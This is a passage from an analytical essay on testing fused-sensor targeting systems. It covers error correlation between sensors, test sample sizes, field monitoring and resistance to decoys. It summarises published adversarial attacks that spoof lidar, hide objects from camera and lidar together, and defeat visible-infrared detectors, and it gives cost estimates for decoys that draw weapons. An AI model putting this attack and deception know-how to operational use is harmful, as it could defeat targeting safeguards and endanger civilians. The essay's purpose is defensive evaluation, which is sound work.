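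In the experiment closest to sensor fusion, each of five networks classified three-dimensional models of handwritten digits from a different angle. The average correlation between their errors was about 0.25, compared with 0.67 for five separately trained networks that read the same images of letters. The comparison is loose because the tasks differed, but it suggests that different inputs help more than different software. A correlation of 0.25 is still far from independence. In the truck example, agreement would be right about 36% of the time.

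Gottschalk and colleagues describe these views as "toy" sensors and caution that the findings do not directly apply to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ much more. That difference is a good reason to expect a lower correlation from real sensors. But real sensors also share weather, obstacles and cues, which the digits did not have.

### Measurements on real sensors

Some engineers expect the errors of real sensors to be nearly independent. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that developers can therefore validate a car's sensors with much smaller datasets. Bad weather affects a camera but not radar, while irrelevant metal objects can mislead radar but are unlikely to mislead a camera. Fog and heavy rain affect both cameras and lidar, but the paper argues that the camera will miss objects while the lidar will report objects that do not exist. This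 physical argument is reasonable, but only a count of the sensors' errors can show whether it is correct.

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) published such a count for cameras and lidar in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same street recordings from the nuScenes dataset and noted whether each detector found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The last two columns below are calculated from their percentages.

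| Objects | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Both, if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |
| Within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Beyond 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| Trucks | 50.6% | 29.3% | 26.4% | 14.8% | 0.51 |
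| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% | 0.31 |

These two detectors did not miss objects independently, even at similar distances. The miss rates are high partly because a detection counted only if it overlapped the object's true position well enough, so placing a truck a few metres too far away counted as a miss for the camera detector. Cao and colleagues also found that the percentages changed when they substituted weaker detectors.

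The study covers only missed objects. It does not show how often both sensors reported something false, so it does not test the 2017 paper's prediction that lidar would report objects where the camera reported none. It also offers no direct evidence about trucks that look like launchers.

A small wildlife study comes closer to measuring joint false detections. For *When One Modality Is Not Enough*, Markoff, Praschl and colleagues (2026) flew drones with visible and infrared cameras over red deer in Austria. A separate detector for each camera tracked anything that looked like an animal, producing a total of 94 tracks on four test flights. Software matched 60 of these into 30 pairs, with one track from each camera, and every pair was a real animal. Of the 34 unmatched tracks, 33 were false.

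Each camera therefore produced false tracks, but no false track from one matched a false track from the other. This supports the safeguard claim, although the sample is small. Even if the 30 pairs were independent cases, the true share of false pairs could be as high as 10%. The false tracks also came largely from background, such as structure in dense forest canopy. A bush that looks like a deer to one camera may well look different to the other, but a tanker resembles a launcher in several ways at once, so different sensors could make the same mistake.

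### How many trucks a test needs

Suppose a buyer wants to show that joint false identification is below 0.25%, the rate that independence would give in the truck example. If the true rate were p, the probability of seeing no joint errors in n independent encounters would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this must be no more than 5% at p = 0.25%, which gives

n ≈ −ln(0.05) / p = 3.0 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,200

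1,200 independent truck encounters are enough if the sensors make no joint errors. With one joint error, the buyer needs about 1,900 encounters, and with two, about 2,500. A system with a true rate of 0.25% would be very unlikely to pass, since it would average three joint errors in 1,200 encounters. Even a system with a true rate of 0.09% would complete 1,200 encounters without a joint error only about a third of the time.

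Showing that the correlation itself is close to zero takes more data. In the best case, where the measured correlation is exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96/√n on either side. Solving for n gives the sample sizes below. The last two columns show what a correlation at the end of that interval would mean in the truck example.

| Correlation to rule out | Paired observations needed | Joint false identification at the limit | Probability of a launcher when both agree |
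|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 380 | 0.73% | 53% |
| 0.05 | 1,500 | 0.49% | 62% |
| 0.01 | 38,000 | 0.30% | 73% |

Halving the limit takes four times as many trucks. The first row is only a rough guide, since 380 trucks would produce about one joint error even if the sensors' errors were independent. A one-sided test, used only to detect a correlation that is too high, would reduce the last row to about 27,000 trucks. For this road, ruling out a correlation of 0.05 may be enough. The buyer could also measure the joint error rate directly instead of the correlation.

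The problem becomes much harder when the acceptable error rate is very low. If a system may fail only once in a million cases, testing it directly takes about 3 million cases without a failure. If the system has two independent channels, each must fail less than once in a thousand cases, and about 3,700 cases are enough to test each of them. But a correlation of only 0.01 would raise the rate of joint failures to about 11 times the limit. The correlation would have to be around 0.001 or less, and showing that would take nearly 4 million paired observations.

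Gottschalk and colleagues point out that assuming independence greatly reduces the testing needed, but proving it can require as much data as a direct test of the whole system. In their most favourable calculation for self-driving cars, a direct test would need 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent channels would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between them would raise it to about 37 billion. Berk, Kroll and colleagues are more optimistic in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (2017). They find testing feasible for several sensors that vote, if their errors are only weakly dependent, though testers must still show that the dependence is weak.

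Traffic on a domestic road can be an inexpensive source of trucks for a targeting test. If there are no missile launchers on the road, every launcher report is false, so testers can count the vehicles that both sensors report as launchers without labelling any of the traffic. The result will be too favourable if the domestic trucks look less like launchers than the trucks where the system will operate.

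### Why pooled results mislead

A camera that records 30 images a second takes 1,200 pictures of one parked truck in 40 seconds. These are nearly the same case repeated, so if neither sensor mistakes that truck for a launcher, the test shows very little about other trucks. Berk and colleagues note that a low sun, a gust of rain or a poorly reflecting object can cause errors in many successive measurements, while the weather can change the error rate for hours. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of lidar detection, warns that there may be fewer independent cases than recorded sequences, because several sequences can come from one drive.

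Repeated passes by the same truck have a similar effect. Suppose 60 trucks each drive past the sensors 20 times, and the results for any two passes by the same truck have a correlation of 0.5. The 1,200 passes are then worth about

1,200 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 114

independent encounters. A test with no joint errors would show only that the joint rate is below about 2.6%, not 0.25%. When testers calculate confidence intervals by resampling, they should therefore resample whole trucks or whole days, not single images.

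Combining different kinds of object can also produce a misleading correlation. Markoff and colleagues used an infrared and a visible-light camera, each with its own recogniser, to tell male deer from the rest by their antlers. Each recogniser was wrong about six of the eight males, and both were wrong about four of them. Both were right about all 18 females and juveniles. The errors have a correlation of about 0.57 across all 26 animals, which suggests that the cameras share a serious weakness, but about −0.33 among the males alone. Growing antlers are warm and show up in infrared, while hardened ones are cold and show up only in visible images, so the two recognisers tended to identify different males. Eight animals are far too few to establish a negative correlation, but the example shows how strongly the result can depend on which animals are grouped together.

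In other cases, the overall figure looks better than the figure for the vehicles that matter. In the driving data, it was 0.40 for all objects but 0.51 for trucks. Testers should therefore make separate tables for each range, type of weather, terrain and vehicle, then weight the joint error rates by the traffic they expect, rather than average the correlations. Suppose joint false identification is 0.1% at short range and 2% at long range. A trial with 80% of its encounters at short range would give a rate of 0.48%, and agreement would appear to be right 63% of the time. If 80% of the encounters in service were at long range, the rate would be 1.62% and agreement would be right only 33% of the time. Littlewood and colleagues likewise point out that software's measured reliability applies only to the environment in which it was tested.

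Separate tables need more data. Four ranges, three types of weather, three terrains and five kinds of truck make 180 combinations, and 1,200 encounters for each would total 216,000. Few buyers could afford that, so they should concentrate on the combinations most likely to mislead both sensors, such as tankers seen end-on at long range. They can over-represent these combinations in the tests, relative to actual traffic, as long as they correct for this when they calculate the overall rate.

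### Monitoring disagreement in the field

In service, nobody knows the true class of most vehicles, but software can log every vehicle on which the sensors disagree. If the association is correct, at least one sensor must be wrong. Analysts can study these cases to find unfamiliar vehicles and weaknesses in a recogniser, and a sudden rise in disagreements may reveal a fault such as the calibration drift that Possenti and colleagues describe. The log is easy to keep and covers conditions that the trials may have missed.

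However, disagreement cannot reveal a mistake that all the sensors make together. In the trial of 1,000 trucks, at least one sensor erred on 83. The sensors disagreed on 66 of those, so monitoring would flag about 80% of the trucks with errors. All the sensors erred on the other 17, so monitoring would miss them and a system requiring agreement would report them as launchers. *Coupled or Independent?* (2026) shows that the same limit applies in medical image analysis when a system compares two yes-or-no answers.

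A third sensor helps only if the majority is right. *ALIVE* (2026) proves that the rate at which a source disagrees with the majority can differ from its true error rate by as much as the share of cases in which the majority is wrong. Measuring that share requires knowing the true answers. The paper also notes that when all the sources make the same error, comparing them cannot reveal it.

A low disagreement rate can therefore mean either that the sensors have become more accurate or that their errors tend to coincide. With independent errors, the two sensors in the truck example would disagree on 9.5% of trucks. Suppose the log shows 6.6% instead. The sensors may each err on 5% of trucks and tend to err on the same scenes, in which case their agreement is right 32% of the time. The same disagreement rate would result if their errors were independent and each error rate had fallen to 3.4%,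 in which case their agreement would be right 87% of the time.

Statistical methods can extract somewhat more from unlabelled data. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) estimates the accuracy of four classifiers from their answers alone, taking three at a time and assuming that their errors are independent. If the trios give inconsistent estimates, the assumption is probably wrong. The method can reveal some shared errors, but it needs four recognisers. It would also fail if all four responded to a type of tanker exactly as they do to launchers, because the two would then be statistically indistinguishable.

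Researchers have also tried to estimate the reliability of real car sensors without knowing the true answers. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (2021) compared such estimates for five sensors with labelled data and found that they had the same order of magnitude. Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, obtained close estimates on another dataset, but these depended on the settings they chose. Knowing only the order of magnitude is not precise enough for the road, because raising the joint false identification rate from 0.25% to 2.5% lowers the probability of a launcher from 76% to 24%.

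Monitoring should therefore include checks on vehicles on which the sensors agree. Even a small random sample would help. Of 30 reported launchers, about 23 will be real if agreement is right 76% of the time, but only about 10 if it is right 32% of the time. Somebody has to identify each sampled vehicle from evidence outside the sensors, such as a report from a person nearby. This should preferably happen before anyone attacks the vehicle because, as the Scud hunt showed, it may be impossible to tell afterwards what it was.

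## Testing against decoys and deliberate deception

Counting joint errors on ordinary trucks measures how often two sensors fail together when nobody is trying to deceive them. An opponent looks for the cases in which both fail and produces more of them. Suppose the radar and the infrared imager have uncorrelated errors, and only 25 of 10,000 trucks are reported as launchers by both sensors. If those 25 trucks all carry the same kind of crane, an opponent who finds this out can put another hundred trucks with that crane on the road.

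Now suppose the opponent adds 100 dummies that each sensor classifies as launchers as often as it does real ones. The system then reports 81 real launchers, 25 trucks and 81 dummies as launchers, so the probability that a reported launcher is real falls from 76% to 43%. The error correlation on trucks is still zero. A low correlation is good evidence about accidental errors, but resistance to deception depends on how hard it is for an opponent to fool both sensors about the same object.

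### Hiding a launcher or faking one

An opponent may want the system to miss a real launcher or to report one that isn't there. Requiring both sensors to agree makes a launcher harder to fake but easier to hide, because the system misses any launcher that either sensor misses. If one sensor's report is enough, faking becomes easier and hiding harder.

The table assumes that hiding a launcher from a sensor lowers that sensor's chance of recognizing it from 90% to 10%. A dummy has a 90% chance of passing as a launcher with each sensor it is meant to deceive, and a 5% chance with any other sensor, the same as a truck. The table also assumes that the sensors err independently.

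| 100 of each object | Reported if both must agree | Reported if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers in the open | 81 | 99 |
| Launchers hidden from one sensor | 9 | 91 |
| Launchers hidden from both | 1 | 19 |
| Dummies that deceive one sensor | 4.5 | 90.5 |
| Dummies that deceive both | 81 | 99 |

A supplier could test the agreement rule against dummies that deceive one sensor and truthfully report that the system rejected more than 95% of them. But the same system would miss 91 of 100 launchers hidden from only one of its sensors.

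Decoys and concealment can both endanger the driver of a fuel truck. Dummy launchers beside a busy road draw weapons towards it. When real launchers are hidden, commanders may decide to accept a report from either sensor instead of requiring both to agree, which in the earlier example raises the number of trucks mistaken for launchers from 25 to 975.

### What a false launcher costs

A rough formula for the opponent's cost is

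cost per false report = (cost of one dummy + development cost / number built) / probability that the system reports it

Suppose a dummy with a launcher's heat pattern costs $1,000, and one that also has its radar echo costs $10,000, leaving out development costs for now. Against an infrared imager alone, each false report costs the opponent about $1,100. If the radar must agree, the system rejects nearly all the cheap dummies, so each false report costs about $22,000 with those and about $12,300 with the better ones. Adding the radar therefore makes deception about eleven times as expensive. But if each false report draws a $100,000 weapon, the opponent still spends far less than the weapon costs.

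The result depends mainly on how much it costs to fake the second signature. Two sensors can both be cheap to deceive even when they rely on quite different physics. If adding the radar echo raised the dummy's cost by only $500, a false report would cost about $1,900, and the second sensor would make little difference.

Development costs matter most when few dummies are built. A million dollars of research adds $100,000 to the cost of each dummy if ten are built, but only $1,000 if a thousand are. A government with a factory can therefore afford deceptions that would not be worth the money for a small armed group. The cost of deception also rises when the defender learns to recognise a design and falls when the opponent finds a new one.

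### Experiments on more than one sensor

Much of the published work concerns self-driving cars. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, tested eight detection programs, three that used lidar alone and five that combined it with a camera. Their attacker knew nothing about the software and could interfere only with the lidar, by sending it false laser returns.

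In the simple version, the attacker created a false object without regard to the camera image. Three of the fusion programs generally accepted it less than 5% of the time. A fourth was much easier to deceive, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack. This is good but limited evidence for the safeguard claim.

The team then placed the false object so that it matched a real car in the camera image. A single camera shows an object's direction but not its distance, so the image did not contradict the lidar. All eight programs were vulnerable. The team tested seven of them with more than 75 million simulated attacks, and at least one attack worked on nearly every car 15 to 40 metres away. The team tried many variations on each car, so this is not the success rate of a single attempt. It tested the eighth program, Baidu's Apollo, in a driving simulator. With real equipment,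 the team showed that it could create false returns at chosen distances from a real car, but it did not fully demonstrate the attack with both the attacker and the target car moving.

The dummies in the earlier table had to deceive both sensors to pass the agreement rule. Here the attacker deceived only one and relied on a true observation from the other. An opponent could do something similar on the desert road by transmitting a launch crew's radio signal near a real fuel truck, so that the system attributes the signal to the truck.

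In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried to deceive both sensors with one object. They altered the shape of ordinary roadside objects, such as a traffic cone, so that a car's software would fail to detect them and the car would hit them. They counted an attack as successful only if the camera and the lidar both missed the object. In digital tests on 100 recorded driving scenes for each of three types of object, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. In a driving simulator, the car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs, but never hit a normal one.

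The physical tests were smaller. On a real road, a lidar mounted on a vehicle detected a normal cube in 84 of 99 frames and the altered one in 1 of 108. The team then lost access to the vehicle, so it tested the two sensors together only on a model road at less than one-sixth scale. The software detected a normal cone at 19 of 20 positions and the altered one at 2 of 20. Both tests used very few objects, so the results are weak evidence about how a new object would perform. The attacker also knew exactly how the software worked, although objects designed against one fusion program succeeded against others about 75% of the time.

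In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) used sensors closer to those used in targeting. They attached patches to a pedestrian to stop a visible-light detector and an infrared detector from recognising them. On 120 pairs of images, the patches defeated both detectors 73% of the time with one type of recogniser and 69% with another. Ordinary-shaped patches of the same size, in the same position, did so only about 5% of the time. A tester who had tried only ordinary patches would have concluded that the two detectors rarely failed together.

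The patches also worked on a real person, though less well under some conditions.

| Condition | Both detectors missed the person |
|---|---|
| Indoors, standing, seen from the front at 4 metres | 73.5% |
| Same, at 6 metres | 71.0% |
| Seen from 15 degrees to the side | 67.0% |
| Sitting | 61.5% |
| Outdoors | 57.0% |
| Seen from 30 degrees to the side | 46.5% |

Each figure comes from about 200 video frames of one scene, so the percentages are less precise than they look. The study tested two separate detectors, not a network that merges visible and infrared features. An extended version, *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023), reports success rates above 80%, adds a method for handling different viewing angles, and applies the approach to vehicles.

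More recent work attacks the merging itself. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (Zhu, Ming and colleagues, September 2026) combines a camouflaged patch with a small shift in the target's apparent position in the infrared image. The fusion network then combines features from two places, which weakens its evidence for the object. The table gives results for COMO, a network designed to cope with misaligned images. An object counts as hidden only if the network misses it at both its true and its shifted position.

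| Dataset | mAP without an attack | Hidden by an earlier two-sensor patch | Hidden by the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroneVehicle (vehicles seen from drones) | 88.1% | 54.5% | 64.2% |
| M3FD (mixed scenes) | 85.8% | 44.4% | 65.8% |
| LLVIP (pedestrians at night) | 92.8% | 24.3% | 57.3% |
| VEDAI (vehicles seen from the air) | 86.3% | 49.8% | 62.5% |

Attacks designed against COMO also worked on two other networks, where they hid 64% to 87% of objects. An opponent would therefore not always need a copy of the system under attack.

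However, the team produced the infrared shift by editing the images, cutting the target out of the infrared image and pasting it back a little to one side. In a test on DroneVehicle, adding the shift raised the success rate of a camouflaged patch from 44% to 60%, so a good part of the result depends on an effect that the study did not produce with a real vehicle. Zhu and colleagues say that the shift represents mismatches between sensors in moving scenes, such as those caused by different exposure times, but an opponent may be unable to control these mismatches. The experiment is better evidence of a weakness in the networks than of a practical way to hide a vehicle.

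*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, April 2026) reviews 48 peer-reviewed studies, published from 2019 to 2025, of attacks on the perception of self-driving vehicles. Most of the studies target one sensor, only a few target fusion, and few include realistic outdoor tests. The review also reports a lack of defences that check whether the sensors are consistent with each other. That is a little too strong, since Hallyburton and colleagues describe one that compares camera and lidar detections. Khan and colleagues also simulate a coordinated attack on a camera and a lidar that creates false objects, and they cite an experiment in which objects interfered with camera, lidar and radar at once.

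Most of these multi-sensor experiments tested ways to hide objects. Success at making a recogniser miss a pedestrian does little to predict success at making it report a fuel truck as a missile launcher. The best evidence on false targets comes from war, where armies have long built them.

### From cars and pedestrians to military targets

Distance is the most obvious difference. Wei and colleagues tested their patches from 4 to 6 metres. At 10 kilometres, one pixel of the camera described earlier covers about 0.6 metres, so most of a patch's outline would disappear. A pattern would have to be much larger to work. Whole dummy vehicles are therefore a more likely threat at long range than small patches. A drone that flies close to its target before attacking would face both dummy vehicles and patches.

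SAR adds another difficulty for the attacker. According to *SRAW-Attack* (2026), changes too small for a person to see can often deceive a recogniser of optical images, whereas SAR recognisers often require more noticeable changes. An analyst viewing the radar image might spot these changes, but a system without an analyst would not benefit. *SAIPAS* (2025) simulates physical attacks meant to work on SAR recognisers from many angles. Both papers cover only radar.

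Few published tests appear to deceive optical and SAR recognisers together, though military laboratories may well have unpublished results. The public benchmarks don't test this either. *M4-SAR* shows its fusion method working in clutter, low contrast and bad weather, none of which involves an opponent. Hirsch and colleagues describe an annual challenge for recognising vehicles from the air, which supplies matching optical and SAR images for training but evaluates entrants on SAR alone. Researchers could use the same kind of matching data to attack both recognisers and count how often both fail. Even in their camera-radar study for cars, Zhou and colleagues disturbed only one sensor at a time.

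Secrecy could make military recognisers harder to attack than open-source driving software. But an opponent can recover and study crashed drones and unexploded bombs, and several of the attacks above worked without full knowledge of the target software. A state also has far more money, time and space for testing than a university team. The published attack success rates could therefore be too high or too low for a military system, and nobody can tell which without testing that system.

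### Decoys in war

In the 1999 Kosovo war, Yugoslav forces set out dummy tanks and guns for NATO aircraft to attack, and estimates of how many real vehicles NATO destroyed still differ widely. The hunt for Iraqi Scud launchers in the 1991 Gulf War left the same uncertainty.

The war in Ukraine has produced many more reports, of uneven quality. The best-supported case is the use of decoy drones. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes unarmed Russian drones whose radar echo is close enough to an armed drone's that defenders treat them as a threat. They cost less than $10,000 each and, according to media reports that Maurin cites, made up half of the drones in Russian attacks. A Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a $10,000 decoy spends fifty times as much as the attacker.

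Ukraine's response included interceptor drones that cost about $2,500. At that price, shooting down a decoy can cost less than building one, so cheaper weapons can reduce the benefit of deception even if the radar cannot distinguish decoys from armed drones. This works in air defence because a mistaken shot mostly wastes an interceptor, but it does not help where a mistaken shot kills someone, such as a truck driver.

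Maurin, who served in a Ukrainian command post and later founded a decoy company, also describes making a fake radio call for help, pretending to speak from a trench that might have been in Russian hands. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an apparent prisoner coming out to check. The call had deceived people relying on a single source, and they revealed their position when they tried to verify it with a second. Maurin presents the effect of such tricks on automated classifiers as a proposal, not an observation.

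Claims about decoys that deceive several sensors are much less certain. Brüggmann (2026), in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg*, reports that Russia has imported about €110 million worth of goods, mostly from China, that customs codes indicate were plastic copies of tanks, aircraft, rocket launchers and other equipment. The article says that the inflatables can now imitate the heat and radio emissions of real vehicles and deceive radar. The trade data are reasonable evidence that Russia is buying inflatables in quantity, but the article cites no test of how well they work.

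*Mockingbird vs. Russian Intelligence* (Safronov, 2026) covers an Estonian company's new radio decoy. The company says it imitates the signals of HIMARS, an American mobile rocket launcher. This is close to the desert road example, since the decoy targets the signals sensor, which seemed best able to tell launchers from fuel trucks.

Accounts from one side of the war need similar caution. Defense Express' *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* describes a dummy launcher that Russian forces left in plain view near much better hidden equipment. The Ukrainian news agency UNN, in *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ*, reports mannequins in false firing positions, apparently to distract drones that use machine vision. Both stories cover decoys that someone had already recognised as fake. Decoys that worked are less likely to make the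 news, because the side that attacked them may still believe they were real. Such reports therefore cannot be used to estimate how often decoys succeed.

Chapple, in *Zebra Trucks*, reports that bold stripes on Russian vehicles could hide them from Ukrainian drones, but that AI experts expect any vivid pattern to work only for a short time. The Ukrainian version, *Камуфляж «зебри»*, quotes the view that a drone will be less effective if its database has no such pattern. Once engineers have enough pictures of striped trucks, they can add them to the training set, and the stripes may then make a truck easier to find.

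Western armies are planning for the same kind of contest. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* that deception is becoming a primary task for uncrewed platforms in the Army's new concept of operations. The U.S. Army's *Fighting Autonomy with Autonomy* includes a scenario in which unattended radios broadcast from empty ground to imitate units responding to a drone attack. The scenario appears to be fictional, so it indicates what planners have in mind but not whether the tactic works.

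### Using inconsistency to expose a decoy

Defenders of fusion can fairly reply that most opponents lack the money or skill to deceive every sensor, and that each extra sensor rules out some cheap tricks. A heated inflatable decoy has little of the metal that radar would detect in a real launcher. A transmitter on empty ground leaves the imagers with no vehicle to detect. The low measured success rate of the simple lidar attack supports this argument.

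If one sensor detects a launcher and the other does not, software can go beyond withholding a report and mark the object as a possible decoy. This would be a poor test on its own, because the sensors in the running example already disagree about 18 launchers and 950 trucks. If the opponent added 100 dummies that deceive one sensor, only about 8% of the marked objects would be dummies.

Comparing the sensors' measurements works better for detecting decoys than comparing class labels. If one recogniser mistakes a real truck for a launcher, its length, heat and radar echo still match those of a truck. A 12-metre vehicle with almost no radar echo doesn't match any truck, whatever its label. A vehicle whose engine stays hot for a week but that never moves is also suspicious. These checks require physical measurements from each sensor, so a buyer should ask for those as well as a recogniser's final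 score.

These checks cannot detect a decoy that is consistent across the sensors. In the second lidar attack, the false object matched the camera image, and none of the defences that Hallyburton and colleagues considered could stop it. A dummy launcher with the right length, heat, echo and radio signal would pass in the same way. A fourth sensor would help if the signature it measures were hard to imitate. Cao and colleagues suggest adding radar to cars for this reason, but they warn that it cannot remove the problem, because changing an object's shape can affect radar as well.

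A check can also give an opponent a new way to hide. One defence in the lidar study rejected an object if laser points seemed to pass through it, which should not happen with a solid car. But an attacker could create the same appearance around a real car and make the software reject it. For cars 50 metres away, the success rate reached 40% or more. In targeting, an army that knows its enemy ignores suspected dummies has a reason to make real launchers look like dummies. The system should therefore treat an inconsistency as a reason to look again, if it has time, and not as proof that an object is harmless.

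### A test with an informed opponent

Testers should begin with real launchers and trucks and no deception, then try to deceive one sensor at a time. For each sensor, they should measure how often they can hide a launcher and how often they can pass off something else as one. They should count these separately because, as the first table shows, a system can be very good at resisting one kind of deception and very bad at resisting the other. The supplier may have already run some of these tests, since single-sensor attacks are much easier to arrange than attacks on several sensors at once.

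The next stage is to use physical objects to deceive several sensors at once. Adding up single-sensor results is not enough, because a change that deceives the radar might also make the heat pattern less convincing, or more. Cao and colleagues found that combining known attacks on cameras and lidar would not achieve their goal, so they had to look for one method that affected both. A tester who stopped after the first failed combination would have wrongly concluded that the system was safe.

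The testers should know how the fusion works: which sensors must agree, what thresholds apply, what the software does when a sensor drops out, and which components the sensors share. A real opponent would probably know less, so a second team, given only the information an enemy could plausibly obtain, can show how much harder the system is to fool without that knowledge. If the informed team succeeds easily and the other team fails, the system's protection depends on secrecy, and the buyer should plan for an enemy capturing a copy.

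Cues need a separate test. Suppose a false radio signal near a line of ordinary trucks makes both the radar and the infrared imager use the lower threshold described earlier, at which each mistakes 15% of trucks for launchers. If their errors are independent, both sensors will mistake the same truck for a launcher 2.25% of the time, nine times the usual 0.25%. The opponent has deceived only the signals sensor and has built no dummies. Testers can reproduce this with a transmitter and a convoy of fuel trucks, and each joint report in that trial is an error that could endanger a civilian driver in real use.

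Tests should match the distances, angles and weather of real use. The success rate of the visible-infrared patches fell by more than a third when the camera moved 30 degrees to the side, so a trial from a single angle could make a deception seem dangerous or harmless, depending on the angle. Once testers have built a dummy, they can repeat the trial at little extra cost. If the system never reports the dummy as a target in 30 independent runs, the true rate of false reports for that dummy under those conditions is probably below 10%. But even at a 10% success rate, an opponent using $1,500 dummies would spend an average of only $15,000 per false report.

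Testers can report how much effort went into trying to deceive the system, although they cannot turn these results into a general probability that it will be deceived. For example, they might report that six people with $200,000 and three months produced a dummy that passed 60% of the time, or that they failed to produce one that passed. They should also report the price of each further copy, because the opponent pays for development only once. The buyer can then compare what an opponent would spend to cause a false report with the cost of the weapon it would draw and with the budgets of likely opponents.

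The testers will need several attempts, as a real opponent would. The supplier will want to retrain the recognisers on the dummies that succeeded, which is worth doing, but the testers should then return with new designs and repeat the trials with ordinary trucks and real launchers. Training a recogniser to reject a dummy may make it reject the launchers that the dummy resembles. Few buyers can afford to repeat the full trial after every software update, so they may have to choose between retesting the cheapest successful attacks often and running a full trial every year or two.
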